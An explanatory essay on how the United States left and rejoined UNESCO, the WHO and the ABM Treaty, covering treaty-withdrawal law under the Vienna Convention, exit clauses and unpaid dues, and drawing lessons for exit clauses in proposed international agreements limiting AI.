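# US withdrawal from and return to UNESCO, the WHO and the ABM Treaty, and what it means for exit clauses in AI agreements

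## How states leave treaties and international organisations

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A state withdraws when it formally ends its own membership of an organisation or its own obligations under a treaty, which lawyers also call denunciation. The state normally announces its decision in writing, which starts a notice period, and the withdrawal takes effect when that period ends. Some states later return, resuming membership or treaty obligations after a withdrawal or a period of inactive membership.

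Since 1983, the United States has announced its withdrawal from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency; and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against ballistic missiles. It has reversed some of these decisions and later announced its withdrawal again. This history has some bearing on proposals for international limits on AI development. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the way such an agreement would loosen or end "has received little attention".

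**US withdrawals and returns, as of 5 December 2026**

| Arrangement | Notice or announcement | Exit took effect | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | 28 December 1983 | 31 December 1984 | October 2003 |
| ABM Treaty | 13 December 2001 | June 2002 | None |
| UNESCO | 12 October 2017 | 31 December 2018 | 10 July 2023 |
| WHO | July 2020 | Never; the US cancelled the notice in January 2021 | Not needed |
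| WHO | January 2025 | January 2026, by the US account | None |
| UNESCO | 22 July 2025 | Due on 31 December 2026 | None so far |

News accounts often confuse the date a state gives notice with the date it leaves. UN News (2025) puts the second UNESCO withdrawal in 2017, although the United States stayed a full member until the last day of 2018, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from UNESCO, Citing Anti-Israel Bias* (2018). Sources also differ slightly on the first notice. *United States informs UNESCO of intent to withdraw* dates it to 28 December 1983, while the chronology in ThePrint has the Reagan administration announcing the decision on 30 December. This two-day difference matters much less than the gap between notice and exit, because a state that has given notice is still a member until it exits. The U.S. State Department (2025) said so when it announced the third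 UNESCO withdrawal, and in early December 2026 the United States still belongs to UNESCO. Whether it still belongs to the WHO is legally disputed.

### Organisations survive an exit; two-party treaties do not

UNESCO's constitution is a treaty with many parties. When one leaves, the others remain bound to each other, and the staff and programmes carry on with less money. UNESCO had 193 members without the United States and 194 once it returned, as KSAT reported in *US formally rejoins UNESCO after five year absence* (2023). Under Article 55 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), such a treaty stays in force even if departures leave it with fewer parties than it needed to take effect, unless the treaty itself provides otherwise.

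When one party leaves a two-party treaty, the treaty ends, because each side owes its promises only to the other. Once the United States had left the ABM Treaty, Russia was as free to build missile defences as the United States was. The law professor Frederic Kirgis notes in *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* (2001) that two parties can also agree to end or change their treaty whenever they like. If one abandons it without the other's agreement, the other can call that a breach, unless international law recognises a ground for leaving.

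The remedies for a breach also depend on the number of parties. Under Article 60 of the Convention, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other state to terminate or suspend it. If the treaty has more than two parties, the others can terminate it only if they all agree. A single state that is specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, but cannot terminate it. For treaties in which one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, a description that fits weapons limits fairly well, any other party may suspend its own performance. Repudiating a treaty without legal grounds counts as a material breach, so these remedies also apply against a state that withdraws unlawfully.

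A state can return to a treaty more easily if the treaty still exists after it leaves. The United States resumed UNESCO membership in 2023 by filing a document of acceptance with the British government, as India Education Diary reported in *The United States becomes the 194th Member State of UNESCO*. Britain is the depositary of UNESCO's constitution (the state or official that holds a treaty's original text and receives notices about it). By contrast, a government that regrets ending a two-party treaty has to persuade the other side to make a new one.

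### The default rules of the Vienna Convention

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, treaties continue by default. Article 42 allows a state to leave a treaty only under that treaty's own provisions or those of the Convention (FCDO, 1980).

Article 54 allows a state to leave a treaty either under the treaty's own terms or at any time if all the parties consent after consultation. The US withdrawals from UNESCO and the ABM Treaty all followed the treaties' own terms.

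Under Article 56, states are presumed to have no right to leave a treaty that lacks an exit clause. A state can overcome this presumption by showing that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice. Finke gives the UN Charter as an example of an agreement without termination conditions. The WHO's constitution also lacks an exit clause, which is one reason withdrawing from the WHO is legally more complicated than withdrawing from UNESCO.

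Article 62 deals with changed circumstances, and the drafters made it hard to use. Kirgis breaks it into five conditions, all of which the state must meet:

- The change concerns circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty.
- The change is fundamental.
- The parties did not foresee it.
- Those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

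A state cannot use the article to leave a treaty that fixes a boundary, or when its own breach caused the change. The Convention defines neither "fundamental" nor "extent", and Kirgis points out that the French text uses *portée*, which could equally be translated as "impact". The difference matters for the ABM Treaty, because new missile threats from third countries would not change the extent of what it forbade but could greatly change the ban's impact on a country that wanted to defend itself. Some states reject the doctrine. The UN Treaty Collection's page on the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* records that Argentina refuses to accept it as a ground for leaving a treaty, and that Chile made a reservation against applying it.

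A state that relies on Article 62 must also notify the other parties, give its reasons and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If any party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after a further twelve months, any of them can start a conciliation process, whose findings are not binding. A government that uses an exit clause avoids most of this. It seemed to Kirgis that in May 2001 President George W. Bush was preparing a changed-circumstances argument against the ABM Treaty, but in December Bush used the treaty's exit clause instead.

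Finke says it is hard to anticipate what would satisfy Article 62 in an agreement limiting AI, but offers one likely scenario, in which a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the agreement's members. However, the article requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and it would be hard to present an event as unforeseen if people were already discussing it when the treaty was drafted. Negotiators who worry about this scenario would do better to write it into the exit clause.

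Under Article 70, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it from the date its exit takes effect, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. Rights, obligations and legal situations that arose from carrying out the treaty before that date remain as they were, so a debt that fell due during membership is still owed. Under Article 43, leaving a treaty does not free a state from obligations it has under international law independently of the treaty.

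Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before the notice takes effect. *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO* reprints a letter of 20 December 1984, sent eleven days before the US exit, in which the Secretary of State told UNESCO's Director-General that the evidence that might have persuaded Washington to "rescind or modify" its notice was lacking. He evidently believed that the United States could still rescind it, which is consistent with Article 68.

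The United States signed the Convention on 24 April 1970 but has never ratified it. President Nixon asked for the Senate's consent, which the Senate has not given. His request is in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). Most other states are parties. The UN listed 118 parties in April 2026, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom, and Seychelles joined on 29 May, according to the *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

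American officials and courts nonetheless use the Convention. The American Society of International Law's *Judicial Interpretation of International or Foreign Instruments* (2014) quotes the State Department's view that "many of the provisions" are customary international law, the body of rules that binds states because they generally follow them and accept them as law. A federal appeals court has called the Convention an authoritative guide to that custom. The State Department's statement does not list those provisions, so anyone who wants to hold the United States to the twelve months in Article 56, for example, must first argue that this period is custom.

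The Vienna Convention's rules also apply as treaty law only to treaties that states conclude after the Convention has entered into force for them (Article 4), and it first entered into force in January 1980. Article 5 extends the Convention to the founding treaties of organisations, subject to each organisation's own rules, but UNESCO's and the WHO's constitutions date from the 1940s. The ABM Treaty dates from 1972. The Convention's rules would therefore apply to all three only as custom, even if the Senate had consented to ratification decades ago. A new treaty on AI would avoid this timing problem, but the United States would still not have ratified the Convention.

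### What an exit clause contains

Drafters usually prefer to write their own exit terms. Finke surveyed the ending provisions of major arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none set specific criteria for when the whole treaty lapses. The provisions mostly cover a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

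A withdrawal clause has to settle who may leave and when. Article XIX of the constitution of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, as published by the Russian legal database Garant, lets a member give notice only after four years of membership. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot withdraw from only part of a treaty unless the treaty allows it. Under Article 67, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign the notice of withdrawal without proving their authority, but the other parties may ask anyone else who signs for proof. Whether the signer had the power to withdraw under domestic law is a separate question.

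Exit clauses differ in whether a state must give reasons for leaving. UNESCO's constitution requires none. Arms-control treaties often contain a supreme-interests clause, which allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has one, and a state that invokes it must send a statement of those events to every other party and to the UN Security Council.

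Lawyers replying to Kirgis in 2001 disagreed about whether anybody can overrule a state's statement that extraordinary events justify its withdrawal. André de Hoogh and Cédric van Assche thought that a court with jurisdiction could decide whether the events had occurred. David Sloss thought the question was political. He had worked in the US government when North Korea gave notice under the NPT in 1993. As he remembered it, the Security Council and the treaty's depositaries pressed North Korea to reconsider and reminded it to explain itself, but never disputed its right to judge its own interests. The wording of the clause supports Sloss's view, since the right to withdraw depends on what the party "decides". De Hoogh also conceded that a court with jurisdiction over the United States would be hard to find. North Korea reconsidered in 1993 but withdrew later, and according to Finke the United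 Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate.

Notice periods vary a good deal. The NPT requires three months and the Food and Agriculture Organization a year. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, so most of them require longer. The length can also depend on when a state gives notice. A UNESCO notice takes effect on 31 December of the following year, which gave the organisation twelve months' warning in 1983 and more than seventeen in 2025. The notice period gives the other parties time to prepare, and the departing government, or its successor, time to revoke the notice.

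Some obligations outlast membership. Members leaving the Food and Agriculture Organization owe dues for the whole calendar year in which their exit takes effect. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a state that has left must still cooperate with investigations that began while it was a member, if it had a duty to cooperate in them (clause reproduced in Open Casebook).

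Exit clauses tend not to cover return, so a state rejoins through the treaty's procedure for joining. It still owes its old debts. When the United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, it owed $619 million from before its exit, more than the agency's annual budget, as The New Arab reported in *US rejoins UNESCO, reversing Trump withdrawal*.

### Assessed and voluntary contributions

Debts like that one come from assessed contributions, the dues that a member must pay according to an agreed scale. Arrears are assessed contributions that are due and unpaid. Voluntary contributions are sums that a member or other donor chooses to give, often for a named purpose.

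Suppose an organisation has a regular budget of $100 million a year, and its scale of assessments assigns 22 percent of that to country A. A owes $22 million a year whether or not it likes the programme. It also chooses to give $5 million a year for building schools. A then stops all payments, gives notice, and leaves two years later. It leaves with arrears of $44 million, which it still owes under Article 70. It owes nothing for the schools, assuming it had signed no binding pledge, but the schools are not built.

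The example also shows why published figures for a country's share can differ. Suppose donors together give the organisation $100 million a year in voluntary money on top of the regular budget. While A is paying, its $27 million is 13.5 percent of total income, but its share of the regular budget is 22 percent. The UNESCO figures probably differ for a similar reason. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* put the US assessment in 2017 at 22 percent of the regular budget, about $80 million a year, and US voluntary money at $1.2 million. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) estimates that American money makes up 8 percent of the annual budget. Much of the gap may come from dividing by a larger total rather than from a fall in the US assessment.

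## UNESCO's first loss of the United States, 1984 to 2003

### The exit clause

UNESCO's original constitution had no exit clause. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia still announced in the winter of 1952–53 that they were leaving, and Poland accused the agency of becoming an instrument of the Cold War. The members then adopted an exit clause in 1954, according to a report by UNESCO's Director-General in *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*. All three countries returned that year.

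Article II, paragraph 6 of UNESCO's constitution allows any member to withdraw by sending notice to the agency's Director-General. The member leaves on December 31 of the year after it gives notice. Withdrawal does not change "the financial obligations owed to the Organization" on that date.

A state therefore waits a year to leave if it gives notice on 31 December, and almost two years if it gives notice a day later. The United States gave notice on 28 December 1983. If it had waited another week, it would have stayed a member through 1985 and could have voted at that year's General Conference, where all members meet every two years to set UNESCO's programme and budget.

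Indonesia gave notice of withdrawal in February 1965 to protest Malaysia's founding and its election to the UN Security Council. It cancelled the notice in July 1966, five months before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

### The American complaints

Jean Gerard, the US ambassador to UNESCO, delivered the notice by hand. The Director-General, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, barely glanced at it, according to Time's *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO*. *United States informs UNESCO of intent to withdraw* quotes three reasons given by a State Department spokesman: UNESCO had politicised nearly everything it dealt with, was hostile to the free market and the free press, and its budget was growing without restraint.

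The quarrel over politics went back to 1974, when the General Conference passed three resolutions condemning Israel. Congress responded by withholding US dues (McHugh 2003, *UNESCO Membership*, Congressional Research Service). In 1976 the members let Israel join UNESCO's European group, which ended its isolation there, though two other resolutions against it stayed in force. President Ford said he was satisfied, and by 1978 Congress had approved the money to pay the debt. The United States had won a partial concession by withholding money, without leaving UNESCO. Its complaints continued into the 1980s. Time's *UNESCO Farewell* reported that the Palestine Liberation Organization received 7 percent of UNESCO's fellowships and study grants in 1981–83.

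The complaint about the press concerned a proposed New World Information and Communication Order. Developing countries had argued since the early 1970s that a few rich countries supplied most of the world's news and covered everyone else badly. Many Western governments accepted that there was an imbalance but disliked the proposed remedies. A 1976 draft declaration would have made states responsible for the international activities of all mass media under their jurisdiction, and other proposals called for licensing journalists or setting codes of conduct for them. UNESCO never adopted the licensing or the codes. Representative Jim Leach led the opposition in Congress to the withdrawal. American Theatre's *U.S. Exits UNESCO* (1985) quotes him as saying that the United States had "prevailed on every major issue facing UNESCO in recent years".

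At the 1983 General Conference, the United States and five allies proposed a budget of $360.6 million for the next two years. The members instead adopted a Nordic compromise of $374.4 million by 126 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against. It paid a quarter of the budget, so the difference would have cost it about $3.5 million over two years. Its larger grievance was that every member has one vote, regardless of how much it pays. When the members had approved a growth rate for the same budget in 1982, the countries that abstained or voted against it were paying 85 percent of the dues.

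The Reagan administration and M'Bow disagreed about whether UNESCO's budget was growing. The administration put real growth at between 3.8 and 5.5 percent over the two years, while M'Bow replied that the budget had shrunk by 13 percent in constant dollars. UNESCO spent much of its money in French francs, which were falling against the dollar, so its costs in dollars could drop while its activities expanded. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, later adjusted for inflation and exchange rates. In *UNESCO* (1992), GAO put real growth for 1984–85 at 7.9 percent a year, which supports the American claim that the budget was growing.

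Many observers thought the real problem was M'Bow, although the notice did not mention him. He made most of the important decisions and many of the routine ones himself. In one survey, only 3 percent of employees thought promotions depended on merit.

### The notice year

Shortly before the notice, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argued in *The U.S. and UNESCO* for threatening to leave. It said M'Bow and the developing-country majority would consider basic changes only once they were convinced that the United States would otherwise leave. The government's plan left room for such bargaining. According to the State Department's *Consultation with France on U.S. Withdrawal from UNESCO* (1983), a cable sent two days before the notice, President Reagan had approved giving notice while participating fully in the organisation.

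Kroeger's *UNESCO Pullout Intent Is Reform* reported late in 1984 that the administration wanted UNESCO to take politics out of its programmes, hold its budget at zero growth and reform its bureaucracy. The administration also wanted new protections for Western governments, which were always in the minority. According to a State Department meeting agenda, Assistant Secretary of State Gregory Newell sent M'Bow detailed suggestions on 13 July 1984, when more than half of the notice period had passed.

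In May, M'Bow had already proposed letting a subordinate, an American, fill vacancies up to a certain level, and setting up five working groups on matters such as duplicate programmes, budgeting and management. The Executive Board, which supervises UNESCO between General Conferences, created a committee on reform, endorsed its recommendations and called for a zero-growth budget for 1986–87.

Newell told Congress that this was inadequate because nobody had set up a way to carry out the committee's recommendations, the programmes that Washington disliked were still running, and the Board had ignored the proposals to protect Western governments. He also objected that the zero-growth resolution allowed 2 percent growth. This is probably the $8 million proviso that Kroeger mentions, since 2 percent of the Board's $391 million base figure is about $8 million.

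The Board could not grant some of what Newell wanted, because it could only recommend a budget and a programme. Only the General Conference could adopt them, and it was not due to meet until 1985. Leach proposed delaying the exit by a year, which would have allowed the Conference to act first. Congress did not pass his proposal, and Newell ruled out a postponement. A monitoring panel that the State Department had appointed in March found that UNESCO's members had taken several concrete steps but had not changed the organisation substantially. The United States left on 31 December 1984.

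The United States kept an observer mission in Paris, and the State Department planned to spend the $47 million it had set aside for UNESCO on similar work through 18 other agencies. The National Academy of Sciences warned that no single body could replace UNESCO in science.

Britain gave notice on 5 December 1984 and left at the end of 1985. Its government acknowledged that UNESCO had made progress and named nine areas where it wanted more. Other member states, some of them Western, accused Britain of relying on misleading information from Jean Gerard, the US ambassador to UNESCO, who had lobbied secretly in November. Singapore also withdrew in 1985.

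### Unpaid dues and budget cuts

UNESCO budgets for two years at a time, and the United States left halfway through the 1984–1985 budget, so it was unclear whether it still owed its dues for 1985. Its assessment was $43.1 million for each year. M'Bow asked four jurists. Three thought that the whole debt arose in 1983, when the General Conference approved the budget, and that the two instalments were only for convenience. The fourth argued that a country's dues end when its membership does. Otherwise, he pointed out, the remaining members could pass a supplementary budget and raise the dues of a country that no longer had a vote.

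Both sides cited the 1954 debate. The American delegation had proposed there that a departing member pay for the entire budget period, but it withdrew the proposal, and the final text does not settle the point. Every member that had left earlier had paid in full, although some only after they returned.

UNESCO seems to have dropped its claim for 1985. In November 1991 its comptroller gave GAO an account that charged the United States $7.8 million for unpaid 1984 dues and nothing for 1985. After credits for the US share of an old surplus and for US advances to the agency's working capital fund, the account showed UNESCO owing Washington about $60,000. The State Department disputed several of the charges, and the account was still open seven years after the exit. McHugh writes that a final American payment of $25.4 million eventually counted as payment in full, which is hard to reconcile with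 the $7.8 million.

In February 1985 the Executive Board recommended against raising other members' dues to cover the loss of American funding. It told M'Bow to reduce spending on staff and administration, and asked members to pay their arrears and make voluntary contributions. GAO calculated that UNESCO's regular budget then fell by 14.3 percent a year in real terms in 1986–87. Compounded over two years, that is about 27 percent, slightly more than the share of the budget the United States had paid. UNESCO officials told GAO that salary scales had not risen between 1985 and 1990.

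### The road back

M'Bow's second term ended in 1987, and the General Conference elected Federico Mayor, a Spanish biochemist, in his place. Mayor gave other officials the power to hire staff and change programme budgets. GAO checked 104 personnel decisions from 1991 and found that these officials had made 102 of them. UNESCO also cut the number of its activities from 2,041 in 1988–89 to 1,354 in 1990–91. But 73 percent of the staff still worked in Paris, and the personnel office's records still lacked 42 percent of consultants' contracts.

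The political disputes faded as the Cold War ended. In October 1988 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted Soviet responsibility for an "exaggerated ideological approach" that had damaged tolerance at UNESCO.

The State Department told Congress in April 1990 that it was too early to consider rejoining. By June 1993 it was recommending a return by October 1995. President Clinton wrote to Mayor in November 1995 that UNESCO had made great progress on the issues behind the withdrawal, but that the United States could not afford to rejoin. *United States' Return to UNESCO* (2003) quotes the department giving the same explanation in 1998.

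Britain returned in 1997 under a new Labour government. Foreign Secretary Robin Cook said that a country with such wide international links ought to belong to UNESCO.

On 12 September 2002, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would return to UNESCO, in the speech in which he sought UN support on Iraq. He said that UNESCO "has been reformed" and that the United States would help it to advance human rights, tolerance and learning. The White House credited changes made since 1999 under a new Director-General, Koïchiro Matsuura of Japan, who had removed about half of the senior posts. The Art Newspaper reported that the administration saw rejoining as another means of fighting the war on terror. The setting also suggests that Bush wanted to show goodwill towards the UN when he needed its help.

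The Senate Appropriations Committee cut the $71.4 million for the return because it did not consider UNESCO reformed, but the House voted 279 to 145 against removing the money. The United States rejoined on 1 October 2003, with an assessment of 22 percent.

### Did leaving force the reforms?

*Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) treats the management reforms after 1984 as an example of the United States securing change at UNESCO. The US notice of withdrawal produced results, since M'Bow's proposals of May 1984 and the Board's sudden interest in zero growth are hard to explain without it.

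The timing of the larger reforms fits the claim less well. GAO found very little management reform before Mayor's election, and it told Congress in June 1992 that the comprehensive effort began only after 1988. M'Bow stayed in office for almost three years after the Americans left, and his term was due to end in 1987 anyway. The members may have refused him a third term partly because of the exits, but GAO's audits do not examine why they chose someone else, and the United States had given up its vote in that election.

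UNESCO probably would have restrained its budget even if the United States had stayed. In a GAO comparison of budgets from 1988 to 1993, UNESCO's grew by an average of 0.6 percent a year in real terms and the Food and Agriculture Organization's by 0.7 percent, while the International Labour Organization's shrank by 1 percent. The United States belonged to both of the other agencies throughout that period. The exit clearly did cause the sharp drop in UNESCO's budget in 1986–87, because it took away a quarter of the dues.

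UNESCO also had management problems while the United States was absent. In the late 1990s, its auditors and senior officials found violations of hiring rules and widespread weaknesses in financial procedures, according to GAO's *Status of Reforms and Budgets of the United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization* (2003). The agency had 70 field locations, 38 of them opened since 1990. Matsuura began his reforms fifteen years after the US exit, and in March 2003, six months before the United States rejoined, GAO judged that they were still in their early phases.

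There is better evidence that the prospect of an American return encouraged reform. GAO had no authority to audit UNESCO, but UNESCO invited it in, opened its files and let it interview about 200 employees. UNESCO had little reason to do this unless it wanted the United States back. GAO's *UNESCO* (1993) records that nine months after the resulting report, UNESCO had acted on eight of the 12 recommendations.

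But satisfying American critics did not always win their support for rejoining. In 2001 the Heritage Foundation acknowledged that UNESCO was much closer to US positions than it had been in 1984, but still advised against returning because it considered membership not worth the cost.

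## UNESCO from the 2011 funding cut to the 2026 exit

### The funding laws of 1990 and 1994

In April 1989 the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which had declared a Palestinian state the year before, applied to join UNESCO. In February 1990 Congress barred US funding for the UN or any UN specialised agency that gave the PLO "the same standing as member states". Specialised agencies, such as UNESCO and the WHO, are legally independent bodies with their own members and dues. The State Department could move the blocked money to its other programmes.

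A second law, from April 1994, forbids the United States to pay assessed or voluntary contributions to any UN-affiliated organisation that admits as a full member state a group without "the internationally recognized attributes of statehood". It does not name the Palestinians, and the ban lasts as long as the group's membership does. The U.S. Code's *Authorization of appropriations; payment of expenses* (2009) reproduces both laws. Neither law lets the president make an exception or requires him to withdraw from the organisation, so the United States could remain a member that owed dues but was forbidden by its own law to pay them.

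UNESCO's governing bodies repeatedly put off the PLO's application for 22 years. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*, from January 2014, gives the votes that ended the delay. On 5 October 2011 the Executive Board recommended admission by 40 votes to 4, with 14 abstentions. On 31 October the General Conference admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions, which met the required two-thirds majority. The United States voted against admission both times.

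The State Department stopped paying UNESCO at once and cancelled a $60 million payment scheduled for November, according to the ACLJ, a conservative American legal group that approved of the decision. The law required the cut. The department's spokeswoman, Victoria Nuland, said Palestine's membership "triggers longstanding legislative restrictions". The Obama administration had opposed Palestine's admission but wanted to keep funding UNESCO, so it asked Congress for authority to waive the laws, which Congress did not grant.

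The argument in Washington was mostly about other UN agencies. The Heritage Foundation's *Do Not Reward UNESCO for Granting the Palestine Authority Membership* defended the funding ban as a deterrent, since paying UNESCO would show the rest of the UN system that admitting Palestine had no consequences. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *After UNESCO, Will Congress Defund Nuclear Non-Proliferation Next?* (2011) warned that the Palestinians were seeking membership in other UN organisations, and that the same law could defund those too. Both papers were describing the effects of an automatic penalty, which makes a threat more believable but also binds the government that made it.

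The 1994 law was a poor tool for bargaining with UNESCO itself. When Congress withheld dues in the 1970s, it could accept a partial concession over Israel and start paying again. Under the 1994 law, payments could resume only if Palestine's membership ended or Congress changed the law, and the membership never ended.

### Unpaid dues, a lost vote and the second exit

UNESCO lost the money quickly because of the American budget calendar. The United States would have paid its 2011 dues from the budget for the fiscal year that began in October 2011, so it still owed the full year's dues on the day of the vote. This left UNESCO $72 million short at the end of a two-year budget of $653 million.

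For 2012–13, UNESCO cut its planned budget by 29 percent, from $653 million to $465 million. The cut was larger than the 22 percent share that the United States was supposed to pay. UNESCO probably had to close the 2011 gap as well, and Israel had also stopped paying, The Jerusalem Post reported. Irina Bokova, the Director-General, cut staff travel by 73 percent and spending on consultants by 70 percent, and abolished more than 40 posts. At the end of 2012, 311 of the 1,854 posts on the regular budget were vacant. She also opened an emergency fund, which had received $75.1 million from donors by late 2013, about two-fifths of the sum cut from the budget. Bokova told the Executive Board in September 2013 that UNESCO had "balanced the books", but she did not think such fundraising could fill the gap for long.

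In November 2013 the United States lost its vote in the General Conference, including on the budget and the choice of Director-General. Under Article IV of UNESCO's constitution, a member cannot vote there if it owes more than its dues for the current year and the year before combined. By then the United States had paid nothing for 2011, 2012 or 2013. It could still speak at meetings, and it kept its seat and vote on the Executive Board. The Congressional Research Service reported that it was still on the board in October 2017.

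US arrears grew by roughly $80 million a year and had passed $550 million by the time the Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal on 12 October 2017. The State Department cited the arrears, the need for fundamental reform and "continuing anti-Israel bias". That July, UNESCO had put Hebron's Old City and the Tomb of the Patriarchs on its World Heritage List and linked them to Palestine. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, called the listing an "affront to history" and described the withdrawal as part of a wider review of American membership in international bodies.

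It was somewhat circular for the United States to leave UNESCO over a debt that US law had created, but leaving did stop the debt from growing. UNESCO put the arrears at $619 million, which is consistent with eight years of unpaid dues, from 2011 to 2018, at about $77 million a year. Coincidentally, Congress had appropriated almost the same amount, $618.6 million, for UNESCO dues in the eight fiscal years before the cut.

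The exit took effect on 31 December 2018. UNESCO lost a member with a Board seat, but it lost no current income because the United States had stopped paying seven years earlier.

### The return of 2023

Congress finally provided a waiver in section 7070 of the spending act for fiscal year 2023. To use it, the president had to report to both houses that it would enable the United States to "counter Chinese influence or to promote other national ...". Either purpose was enough, so this test was easy to meet. The Jerusalem Post described two stricter limits. The waiver would expire on 30 September 2025, and it would also lapse if the Palestinians gained full membership of the UN or of another specialised agency without a peace agreement with Israel. Congress had in effect accepted Heritage's argument about deterrence while making an exception for UNESCO.

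The State Department made the required finding on 6 May 2023. On 8 June it proposed to UNESCO that the United States rejoin in July. The letter, from Deputy Secretary of State Richard Verma, noted progress in taking the politics out of UNESCO's debates on the Middle East and in reforming its management, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US rejoins the UNESCO. What’s China got to do with it?*

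The United States also needed special terms for its $619 million debt, which under the ordinary rules would have barred it from voting in the General Conference. An extraordinary session of the Conference accepted the terms on 30 June by 132 votes to 10. Approval required two-thirds of the votes for and against, or 95 votes. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported 10 abstentions, while The New Arab reported 15.

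TASS also reported that the United States could pay its debt in instalments. If it rejoined before 31 July, it could stand for the Executive Board and vote until the 43rd session of the General Conference, due in 2025. To allow this, the members suspended some of the Conference's rules and accepted that the failure to pay had been due to circumstances beyond American control. Accepting this was generous, because Congress had written the laws that blocked payment and could have repealed them at any time.

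Russia's representative, Rinat Alyautdinov, accused the United States of lecturing others on the rule of law while haggling for privileges. Iran, Syria and Palestine also objected to the financial terms, while Iraq, Algeria, Libya and Mauritania welcomed the American return (Al-Monitor, 2023). The objectors had a fair point about equal treatment, but most members evidently cared more about getting back a country that would pay 22 percent of the regular budget. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the vote would "restore U.S. leadership on a host of issues" (Los Angeles Times, 2023).

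Republicans in Congress objected to the cost of rejoining. In October 2023, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Michael McCaul wrote to Blinken about it. His *Letter to Sec. Blinken Regarding Decision to Rejoin UNESCO* (2023) puts the arrears at $612 million and annual dues at more than $75 million. McCaul complained that the State Department and UNESCO had promised the year before that the United States would not have to pay the full debt, and that the department had then agreed to pay all of it.

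The administration asked Congress for $150 million to cover dues and arrears, according to JURIST's *US to rejoin UNESCO 5 years after leaving over Palestine membership* (2023). Dues were about $75 million, which would leave $75 million for the debt. At that rate the United States would need more than eight years to pay it off, but the waiver had only a little over two years left, and the special voting terms were also due to end in 2025. Even if Trump had lost the 2024 election, the United States would have needed new decisions from Congress, and probably from UNESCO's members, to remain a paying member with a vote.

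### China and standards for AI

At home, the Biden administration argued for rejoining UNESCO mainly as a way to counter China's influence. Blinken told a Senate subcommittee in March 2022 that China was gaining influence through its work in UNESCO and its dues, while the United States was "not present to shape the discussion". McCaul, who had heard this argument many times, thought it lacked substance. He wrote that the State Department's memorandum justifying the waiver did not explain how rejoining would reduce Chinese influence, and that the committee had repeatedly asked for a strategy and not received one. The department's entire fund for countering Chinese influence was $325 million that year, a little over half of what the United States owed UNESCO.

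Cottiero and Haggard describe China's gains in more detail. By 2020 China was the largest contributor to UNESCO's regular budget. It was also increasing its voluntary contributions, which it earmarked for purposes it chose, such as education projects in Africa run with Chinese institutions. They also argue that China can take the lead in UNESCO on standards for using AI in education. Who leads the drafting could matter, because China cares most about controlling what people create and share online, whereas the European Union tends to put privacy and consumer protection first. Brookings raises a similar concern about the United States missing UNESCO's discussions of generative AI in schools.

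On AI, Cottiero and Haggard argue that China has an opportunity to influence standards, but they do not name one that it has written or changed. Their strongest examples of Chinese influence concern Tibet and Xinjiang. In 2017 UNESCO approved the Hoh Xil plateau as a Chinese World Heritage site over the protests of Tibetan activists. In February 2025 a Uyghur linguist who had criticised China was taken off the speakers' list at a UNESCO conference on language technology. These examples do not fully support the case for American membership, because the United States was a member both times, though in 2017 it had no vote in the General Conference.

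Still, China was among the countries that dissented when the United States asked to return, according to The New Arab. This suggests that Beijing thought American membership made a difference.

### The notice of July 2025

President Trump's second administration ordered a review of UNESCO early in 2025, and on 22 July the State Department gave notice of withdrawal. In *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural*, the department's spokeswoman, Bruce (2025), said that membership was no longer in the national interest. She accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" and of focusing too much on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a list of targets for reducing poverty and protecting the environment, which she called a "globalist, ideological agenda". She also objected to Palestine's membership, which had begun almost fourteen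 years earlier.

A White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, added that UNESCO was "woke" and had a pro-China bias. The Biden administration had rejoined because of Chinese influence, which the White House was now giving as a reason to leave. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, replied that the withdrawal "cedes more ground to U.S. competitors, especially China", WKOA reported. Al-Monitor's *How US exit from UNESCO helps China* (2025) makes the same case for the Middle East, where Beijing has used UNESCO to build ties.

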